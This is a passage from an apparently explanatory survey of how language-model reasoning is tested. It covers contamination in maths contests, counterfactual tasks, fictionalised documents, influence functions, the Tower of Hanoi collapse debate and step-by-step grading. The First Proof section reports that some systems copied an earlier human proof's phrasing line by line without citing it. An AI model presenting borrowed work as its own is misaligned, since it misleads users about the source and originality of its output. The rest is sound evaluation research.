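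A contest guards against recall only for models that existed before it. GPT-5 had the highest average in the study and scored 95.0% on AIME 2025, where the top 1% of human participants scored 84.4%. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after the contest, so its score could reflect recall. New contests can also contain versions of old problems. Balunovic and colleagues found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, mostly easier ones, and for one HMMT problem.

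A problem with no precedent online may still need only a familiar method, as any new version of the shrimp problem does. A model that has already learned the method doesn't have to discover one to solve the problem.

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, uses problems that should be much further from anything in print. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported on its first round in February 2026, when the team published ten lemmas (minor theorems that help to prove larger ones) and invited anyone to try them. In the team's own tests, language models produced confidently worded proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two turned out to exist already. An archived web page sketched the proof of another lemma, yet the models failed to fill in the gaps. So a source in the training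 data may help a model but not be enough for it to produce a correct proof.

OpenAI believed that six of its ten solutions were probably correct, but human experts had given its models feedback along the way. When Howlett wrote, nobody had fully checked the submissions, though mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six.

For the second round, in June 2026, the team ran the systems itself, gave them no human help, and had 30 mathematicians vet the proofs. Ten researchers each contributed a problem they had solved but not published. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported that the best of four systems solved six of the ten. That system came from ETH Zurich and used three companies' chatbots to check and improve ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own came third. Three problems remained unsolved.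 Only publicly available models could take part, which excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

Nobody could have solved those six problems by recalling published solutions to them, but systems could still recall methods. Several solved the second problem by adapting an earlier human proof of a similar result, and in places they copied its phrases line by line without citing it. Lauren Williams, a member of the First Proof team, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature in subject or proof ideas. That fits the view that models depend on familiar methods, though three problems are very few to judge by. Mathematicians also routinely adapt known proofs, which requires recognising that a proof applies and working out what to change.

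Problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad require the solver to work out more of the method. They give sentences in a little-known language with translations, and the solver has to infer the grammar and translate new sentences. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues tested models on the 2026 problems in *The IOL-AI Challenge* and had the official jury grade five systems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the gold-medal threshold of 70, and would have come fourth among 255 contestants. The models had some knowledge of the languages, but the researchers concluded that this didn't explain the models' success. General techniques for such puzzles can still be learned, and most human contestants prepare by solving past problems.

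### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Changing one rule of a familiar task makes the usual answer wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 such tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They described a task as a function *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*), where *x* is the input and *w* is the conditions under which the task takes place. Most tests of generalisation change *x*, but Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed *w* and told the model about the change. They expected a model with a general procedure to do about as well as on the original task.

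Addition in base 9 is the simplest case. Take 36 + 47, which is 83 in ordinary arithmetic. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine. In the right-hand column, 6 + 7 makes thirteen, or one nine and four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. The left-hand column gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 84. The procedure is the one taught in school with a different carrying point. (A sum with no carrying, such as 23 + 45, comes to 68 in both bases, so it can't show which rule a model followed.)

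A model that could apply the new rule might still fail because it did not understand it. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, which for arithmetic asked for the next whole number. In base 9, for example, the number after 28 is 30. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 when it was prompted to work through the additions step by step.

| Task | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
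|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number (check) | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit addition, no examples | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Two-digit addition, 1 example | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| Two-digit addition, 16 examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 passed the check in base 9 nine times out of ten but got fewer than four sums in ten right, so misunderstanding the rule can explain only a small part of the drop. Without examples, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but less common. This suggests that familiarity with a base helps. The other three models, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, often failed the base-9 check, which makes their very low addition scores harder to interpret.

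Showing GPT-4 a single worked sum raised its accuracy at base-8 addition from 60% to 97%. One sum could hardly have taught it to add in base 8, so it must have had most of the ability already and failed to use it. Wu and colleagues emphasised that a gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16 even after 16 examples. They also accepted that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and described them as a continuum.

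"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested whether GPT-4 could judge if four-move chess openings were legal. GPT-4's accuracy was 87.8% with the normal starting position but 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped places, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It correctly answered every check question about where the swapped pieces stood, so it could identify the new position but not reliably use it to judge legality.

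Some of these tasks may be harder as well as less familiar. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this, and there may be no objective way to make two versions equally hard.

Tests on newer models have also found large drops, though some of the clearest figures come from small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on problems with counterfactual rules, and a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Such drops alone don't show that a model reverted to the usual rule. *MatheMagic* (2025) measures this directly by counting how often a model's answer would be correct in standard arithmetic. The less capable models in that study kept giving such answers even after many examples of the new rule.

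A related test removes the difficulty from famous puzzles. A river-crossing puzzle, for example, becomes trivial if the boat can hold everyone. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that leading models of the time solved the original puzzles but tended to fail the trivial versions, making errors that reflected the originals. They failed even when they could solve problems that had the same logic but a different description. Recall best explains these failures, because the models evidently had the ability that the trivial versions required.

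Success under a changed rule also needs interpretation, because the model may still be relying on the familiar rule. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses the addition prompt from Wu and colleagues and shows a model's response to 66 + 50 in base 7. The model converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts the sum back to 146 in base 7. The answer is right, and the method works for any two numbers. The response shows that the model can translate an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, but it doesn't show that the model can add directly in base 7.

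### Documents with replaced facts

When a question comes with a document, a model may answer from the text, from what it learned about the subject in training, or from both. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) separates these sources by rewriting the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics. It replaces the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones to make ten versions of each text.

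As in the shrimp template, the replacements must keep the logic intact. If 14 casualties consist of 9 injured and 5 dead, for instance, the new numbers must also add up. Dates must stay in the same order, and numbers within a plausible range of the originals. Each text has 12 questions. Some ask for a fact stated in the text, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about time or some other inference.

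All nine models' accuracy on reasoning questions fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points when the invented facts changed the answer, and every drop was statistically significant. When the answer stayed the same, the results ranged from a drop of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three drops were significant. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the models. The last column shows what share of the wrong answers to the fictitious reasoning questions repeated the real-world answer.

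| Model | Reasoning, answer changes | Reasoning, answer stays the same | Stated fact, answer changes | Errors repeating the real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 | −1.7 | −3.1 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −8.0 | +0.4 | −7.8 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −6.6 | −1.6 | −5.0 | 1.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −7.8 | −6.0 | −6.0 | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −6.6 | +1.5 | −1.9 | 3.2% |

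Familiar facts help, but the models were not just reciting them. If they had ignored the document and recalled the real answer, their errors should often have matched it. Across the nine models, only 1.0% to 3.2% of errors on reasoning questions matched the real answer.

GPT-OSS-120B's score fell almost as much on fictitious documents when it only had to find a stated fact as when it had to reason, so the drop is not specific to reasoning. Part of it may come from the difficulty of reading text full of unfamiliar names. A model may also use its memory to make up for misreading a real document, which it can't do with a fictitious one. If so, the score on real documents overstates how well the model reasons from a text, and the score on fictitious ones is more accurate.

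Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered 92.3% of all the questions about fictitious documents correctly, compared with 95.7% of those about real ones. The version of OLMo-3-7B that writes a chain of thought did much better on both kinds of document than the version without one, but the gap between its scores on real and fictitious documents was slightly larger. Accuracy fell as the share of real facts replaced with invented ones rose towards half, then partly recovered as the share rose further, perhaps because a wholly invented text conflicts with less of what the model has memorized.

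*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) reports a drop in accuracy that is tied more specifically to reasoning. It altered the facts in databases and compared accuracy on the original and altered versions. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both when it only had to look up a cell, but its accuracy on the altered versions was 10.1 points lower for harder questions and 18.9 points lower for the hardest. The paper attributes this to models falling back on familiar knowledge as the reasoning gets harder. The low rate of real answers in MemoReason is a reason to be cautious about that explanation, because the growing gap could also come from small disturbances that add up over several steps.

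### Whether sensitivity to content counts against reasoning

People reason less accurately when the content is unfamiliar, so a system whose accuracy also depends on familiar content may still be reasoning. For example, take the argument that all shrimps are animals, and some animals live in the sea, so some shrimps live in the sea. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the animals that live in the sea might not include any shrimps. The flaw is much easier to notice if we replace "live in the sea" with "live in the desert", even though the form is identical.

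Psychologists call this a content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen et al., 2022) compared people with language models on three tasks, including judging whether arguments like the one above are valid. Both people and models answered more accurately when the content supported the correct logical inference. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-4, whose accuracy on logic problems fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when they rewrote the premises to contradict common sense.

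People are also sensitive to a problem's content, so if people reason, this sensitivity alone can't show that a model doesn't. It does count against the stronger claim that the model applies rules of logic to the form of a problem regardless of its subject, because such a system would have no content effect. The effect also makes a model less robust, since a user who relies on it to follow unusual premises will get more wrong answers.

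People and models can make similar errors for different reasons, and a model trained on human writing might reproduce human mistakes without sharing the process behind them. Wu and colleagues suspected that people could cope with unfamiliar rules given enough time, but did not test this. The comparison with people also depends on how much accuracy drops. GPT-4 kept most of its accuracy on the rewritten logic problems, much as a person might. Its near-guessing on the altered chess openings is harder to excuse by that comparison, because a player who knows where the swapped pieces stand could presumably work out how they move.

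### Tracing answers back to the training data

All these experiments infer what a model remembers from its answers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined the training data instead. They looked for the training documents that had made particular responses more likely in two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

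The direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see what changed, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

influence of document *x* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, *L* is its training loss on the document, and *f* is the log-probability of the response. The last term, ∇*L*, describes how the loss on the document changes with the weights. The matrix **H** contains the second derivatives of the total training loss, and its inverse is used to estimate how far the document would move the weights. Multiplying by ∇*f* converts that movement into a change in the response's log-probability. A positive score means the document made the response more likely. **H** is too large to compute for models of this size, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation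 that leaves out some of the weights, including those for attention.

For each model, the researchers scored 5 million documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. The researchers then looked for each question's answer in the 500 documents that were most influential for it. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only two of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, they found the answers to 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions.

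Many influential documents for the slope questions instead showed how to compute a slope. One was a JavaScript function that computes (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Documents giving the procedure in code or mathematics appeared among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others with different numbers. This correlation was mostly absent for questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, so shared wording can't explain most of the correlation.

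This supports the idea that the models had learned procedures from text and applied them to new numbers. It also fits the First Proof results, where an adapted method could solve a problem with no published answer. But the influence scores only show which documents shaped a response, and don't show what computation the model performs when it writes one.

The 5 million documents were also only a small sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, but consider this unlikely because the influential documents were so relevant. The sample also contained the answers to many individual steps, though not near the top of the rankings. For very common calculations, a low ranking may be only weak evidence against memorisation. If 3 × 7 = 21 appears in thousands of documents, removing any one of them would barely change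 the model, even if it had memorised the answer from all of them together.

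## Raising difficulty step by step in controlled puzzles

GSM-Symbolic changes the details of a problem while trying to keep its difficulty the same. Another kind of test keeps a puzzle's rules fixed and makes the puzzle larger step by step to find the size at which a model starts to fail.

The Tower of Hanoi is the puzzle researchers use most. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, stands on the first of three pegs, and the solver must move it to the third. The solver can move only the top disk of a stack and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

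In a puzzle like this one, only the size changes. A fixed benchmark doesn't allow this control, and a difference between scores on two years of AIME could come from difficulty, contamination or both. A simulator (a short program that carries out each move and rejects illegal ones) can also check any puzzle solution and find its first wrong move, whereas final-answer accuracy on a word problem checks only the last number.

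### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for 3 pairs |
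| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to *n* |

Most experiments compared a reasoning model with a closely matched model that doesn't write a long chain of thought. One pair was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and the other was DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. Any legal sequence of moves that reached the goal counted as correct, even if it wasn't the shortest.

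On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues called a collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks.

Reasoning models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they unexpectedly used fewer, even though most of their responses were well below the token limit. The decline was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest in Claude. The simulator also checked the candidate solutions in Claude's chains of thought. On small puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tended to find the correct solution late, and beyond the collapse it found none.

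Two more results seemed to count against the models. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt did not help them, and their failures were only weakly related to the length of the solution. Claude made more than 100 correct moves in the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing with three pairs it made an error at about the fourth of 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. They concluded that reasoning models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

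### How small errors add up

Accuracy can fall steeply as puzzles get longer even if the model reasons in the same way throughout. Suppose it gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects an error. Its chance of getting all *L* moves right is then *p*ᴸ.

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
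| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the 8-disk puzzle 77% of the time, but the 12-disk puzzle only 2% of the time. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. DeepSeek R1 solved the 8-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time. Squaring that gives about 3% for 9 disks, and at that rate 25 attempts would all fail more than 40% of the time, so R1's collapse at 9 disks needs no special explanation.

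A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, though. With 8 disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the 5-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude solved it nearly every time. Claude also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, despite getting past move 100 with 10. Its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

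### Objections and replies

The best-known criticism, Lawsen's short comment *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributes the collapse to the design of the experiments. It is informal, and Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The revised version withdraws an assumption that models list every intermediate solution as they go and corrects a token count that was off by a factor of two, but it still cites the paper it criticises under another paper's catalogue number. Some of its objections are sound despite these mistakes.

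One objection is that the solutions are too long to write out. At about ten tokens a move, 12 disks take 41,000 tokens and 13 disks take 82,000, which is over the limit. Some models also stopped early and wrote that the pattern continues. But 8 disks take only about 2,500 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks and replied that the first wrong move usually comes early, around move 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks. Saving space doesn't easily explain a wrong move at that point.

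Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting where the last one ended, and ran ten trials at each puzzle size. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. It also wrote fewer tokens per request on puzzles it couldn't solve, so the length of the full solution is probably not the only reason for the falling effort.

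The objection about River Crossing is correct. Six or more pairs can't cross safely in a boat that holds three, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. The revised paper leaves them out and cites the failures at three pairs, where the solution has only 11 crossings. This is the strongest of the replies, because a model that was right 99.9% of the time at each crossing would complete all 11 about 99% of the time, so rare slips adding up can't explain the collapse. The same applies to Checker Jumping, where models collapsed on a puzzle with a 24-move solution.

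When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, it reliably solved them with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back, so every actor stays with their own agent, and 100 pairs get across in 197 trips. The boat for three allows few safe sequences, and the solver has to search for one. Gemini also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size that Shojaee and colleagues used for three pairs, so even in 2025 not all reasoning models failed on that short puzzle.

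Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 reportedly did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says there were too few trials for a proper statistical test. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. This is a reasonable objection, since the recursive solution is a textbook exercise. But if a model can produce the method on request, it doesn't fail to list 255 moves because it lacks the method.

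Other critics blamed the random choice of tokens. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness because the software then always picks the most likely token. Shojaee and colleagues reran R1 at temperature zero and it still collapsed, at 8 disks instead of 9. So random sampling isn't the main cause, though the model can still make errors because its most likely token may be wrong. The test is also limited because each number of disks has only one starting position, and at temperature zero a model should give much the same answer to it every time, so repeated attempts add little. A single response per size can be misleading. In Blocks World, R1 collapsed at 4 blocks at temperature zero but not until 30 with sampling.

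The experiment that gave models an algorithm has a different flaw. Critics had suggested that the algorithm didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi because the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the less familiar Checker Jumping puzzle and again saw no improvement. But the Checker Jumping algorithm in their prompt is a backtracking search, which tries every legal move and retreats from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to find the solution, so the result doesn't show that models fail when they only have to carry out known steps.

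Lawsen also noticed that the original Blocks World prompt required the *shortest* solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, even though any valid solution counted. The prompt printed in the revised paper requires only a sequence of moves.

### Long tasks with the plan supplied

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separate planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They argue that the models in the Tower of Hanoi experiments knew the plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves, but failed in execution.

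One experiment tested execution alone by giving models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or knowledge from training. The models were from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without writing any intermediate steps.

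All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having gotten every total right. Larger models stayed correct for more turns, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. To test whether this was due to the length of the conversation or the errors already in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length matters. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it, but earlier mistakes did not affect reasoning models.

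Writing a chain of thought greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single response. In one test, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without a chain of thought, while R1 managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Small gains in accuracy per step may account for much of the progress between models. If that accuracy is a constant *p*, the length at which success drops to 50% is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), which gives 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely show on a short test.

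Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant, independent error rate fits long repetitive tasks poorly. They suggest instead that small inaccuracies in attention build up over the length of the task, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Let *c* be the length of the task, *r* a measure of noise, and *q* the number of directions in which an error can plausibly occur. For *q* = 2, their formula simplifies to

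accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

Suppose we choose *r* so that this formula and the constant error rate both give 77% accuracy at 255 moves. At 31 moves, the constant rate gives 97% and the formula almost 100%. At 1,023 moves, the constant rate gives 36% and the formula 9%. The formula therefore produces near-perfect accuracy on small puzzles followed by a sharp fall, much like the curves that Shojaee and colleagues saw, without any change of method.

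Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 on eight tasks, including reversing a list and applying a chain of linear transformations. Over about 200,000 prompts, it fitted well in most cases, but the results deviated from it systematically in some, and it failed completely in one. A good fit doesn't prove that attention is the source of the errors, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many curves that start flat and then drop.

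### Later models and better-controlled sizes

Newer models fail at larger sizes than older ones do, but not on every puzzle. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine tasks, each with at least five difficulty levels. The tasks included the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and Boolean satisfiability, where the model must find true or false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro Preview over 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking failed at much lower difficulty levels. Averaged over all the models and tasks, performance fell most between levels 3 and 4.

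GPT-5 Pro solved the satisfiability problems up to level 6 but collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi at level 4, a level that Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve Rubik's Cube at level 6, although it collapsed often elsewhere. A single threshold for each model would hide these differences. The text of the study doesn't give the number of disks at each level or the number of attempts, so its thresholds can't be compared with those from 2025. The study also defines a collapse as a response with no complete, readable solution within the token budget, and counts a complete but wrong solution as an ordinary failure.

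Whether accuracy falls gradually or abruptly as puzzles grow can't distinguish algorithmic reasoning from pattern matching. Utsho and colleagues expected genuine algorithmic reasoning to degrade gradually and pattern matching to collapse abruptly. But their paper also uses the formula *p*ᴸ for the Tower of Hanoi and notes that it leads to a sharp collapse, so even a model that follows the correct algorithm would fail abruptly if it made occasional slips.

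Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) designed *BeyondBench* to address the earlier objections. Their software generates new problems, confirms that each has a solution, and accepts any valid answer. It also leaves out problems whose solutions would take up too much of a model's token limit. For a model that can write 32,000 tokens, the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzle has 8 disks, and its solution takes about 3,060 tokens to write out. Gemini 2.5 Pro still averaged 56% on the hardest group of tasks, so unsolvable puzzles and excessive output can't fully explain failures on large problems.

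### Planning, execution and choice of strategy

Execution errors are the most likely explanation when the solution follows a known routine and the first mistake comes after dozens of correct moves. Researchers can test this by supplying the routine and asking for one step at a time. *LEAD* (2026) does this with the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The prompt gives the best strategy and the current position but none of the history, and the model must write both its next move and the resulting position. Researchers can then tell whether the model chose a wrong move or updated the position incorrectly, which they couldn't do from a list of moves alone.

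More reliable execution wouldn't fix planning failures, since a model can carry out a bad plan perfectly. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns at the Tower of Hanoi, the pair began to struggle with just 4 disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting any closer to the goal. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) traces failures on long tasks to short-sighted early choices, from which models that pick one step at a time rarely recover. Making the model look ahead and compare whole sequences of steps kept it on a correct path for much longer.

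The choice of strategy depends partly on what the test accepts. A model that writes a ten-line program for 15 disks has picked a better method than listing 32,767 moves, but it gets no credit from a simulator that expects a list. Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-5's overall accuracy dropped by about 17% without access to tools. A model's accuracy curve without tools measures how well it works by hand, and may poorly predict how large a problem it can solve when it can choose its method.

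The most useful puzzle for showing that a model can't plan has a short solution that the model can't find, even though it can apply the rules correctly to any single move. The 11-crossing River Crossing puzzle comes close to this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 10-disk Tower of Hanoi does not, because a model that knows the method could still make a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves.

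## Grading the written steps

Suppose a model solves the original shrimp problem by writing that peeling takes 30 minutes and sautéing takes 15, for a total of 45 minutes. The solution would get full credit for final-answer accuracy, because 45 is right. But the model swapped the two times, since peeling takes 15 minutes and sautéing takes 30. Anyone grading the steps would reject the solution at its first line.

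A simulator can grade every move in the Tower of Hanoi because each one is either legal or illegal. But models write most solutions in ordinary language, so a grader must first decide what counts as a good step.

### Four criteria for a step

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sorted the many criteria that researchers use into four. A step has groundedness if it agrees with the information in the problem. It has validity if it contains no errors, which usually means that it follows from what came before. It has coherence if the earlier text has supplied everything it relies on, and utility if it helps to reach the right answer. A solution to the shrimp problem could violate each of these separately:

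| Criterion | A step that fails it | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | "The cook has 80 shrimps." | The problem gives 90 |
| Validity | "Peeling 90 shrimps at 6 a minute takes 30 minutes." | 90 ÷ 6 is 15 |
| Coherence | "Now add the 30 minutes of sautéing." | The 30 is right, but no earlier step worked it out |
| Utility | "The cook could peel 360 shrimps in an hour." | This is true but doesn't help |

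Some researchers measure a step's utility by comparing it with a reference solution. Others estimate how likely the model is to reach the right answer after that step, which can reward mistakes. For example, a model might wrongly write that peeling takes 30 minutes in a problem whose answer is 45. If it then works out the sautéing time correctly, it will answer 60. It will answer 45 only if it gets the sautéing time wrong too. If it usually makes both errors together, the invalid first step will score well.

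A grader that is good at judging one criterion may be poor at judging another. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results and found that graders' performance at judging validity correlated with their performance on coherence, but only weakly with their performance on groundedness.

### Translating steps into logic

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduces PrOntoQA, a test in which software checks every step the model writes. Each problem states a few general rules and one fact. For example, a problem may state that every cat is a carnivore, no carnivore is herbivorous, and Fae is a cat, then ask whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. Other versions use invented words such as "wumpus", so that knowledge about real animals doesn't help.

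A small grammar generates all the sentences, and a program can use the same grammar to parse a model's sentences into logical formulas. "Fae is a cat" becomes cat(fae), and "Every cat is a carnivore" becomes ∀*x* (cat(*x*) → carnivore(*x*)). The program then checks whether each new formula follows from earlier ones by modus ponens, the rule that yields carnivore(fae) from the two example formulas.

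The program also checks whether the step belongs to the reference proof. If carnivores are mammals, a model may validly write that Fae is a mammal, but this doesn't help show that she isn't herbivorous. Saparov and He call such a step misleading.

The models tested, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, are now many generations old. On five-step problems with invented words, 93.2% of the steps from the best InstructGPT model were valid in the strictest sense. Yet its accuracy on these problems fell to chance when the prompt listed the rules in the opposite order from the proof. In its failed proofs, the first departure from the reference proof was most often a valid but misleading step. The smaller models were more likely to go wrong first by making an invalid step or skipping one.

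InstructGPT could therefore apply the rule but often chose badly where to apply it, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro later made legal moves in the Tower of Hanoi without getting closer to the goal. Final-answer accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two abilities. However, the method depends on very simple sentences and a single rule of inference, and it counts any sentence it can't parse as wrong.

### Finding the first wrong step

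In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had human experts with doctoral-level training grade less restricted mathematics. The dataset contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that every step was correct. Steps after the first error are hard to judge. In the faulty shrimp solution, for example, 30 + 15 = 45 is correct arithmetic on two wrong numbers.

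One problem is to find a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208° but then writes that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The two sides have opposite signs, so the experts marked this step as the first error.

Half of the solutions had right final answers, but many of these contained a wrong step:

| Source of problems | Solutions with right answers | Share of these with a wrong step |
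|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% |

For these models, a right answer to a grade-school problem was good evidence of a valid solution, but a right answer to an Omni-MATH problem was very weak evidence. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger models may produce fewer invalid solutions with right answers.

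ProcessBench then tests whether an automatic judge can find the same errors. Some judges are process reward models, which are trained to score each step. A typical one estimates the probability that the solution is still valid after each step, and the first step where this falls below 0.5 is its guess at the error. Other judges are ordinary language models prompted to look for mistakes. The benchmark scores both kinds by

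F1 = 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge picks the right step and *b* is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A judge that accepts everything has *b* = 100% but *a* = 0, so it scores zero.

OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 out of 100, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5, and GPT-4o 61.9. The best process reward model, which Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels for individual steps, scored 56.5. Another, Math-Shepherd, scored 31.5. Its training labels record how often a model reaches the right answer from a step, so they measure the step's utility. When models often reach right answers through wrong steps, such labels will mark many wrong steps as good.

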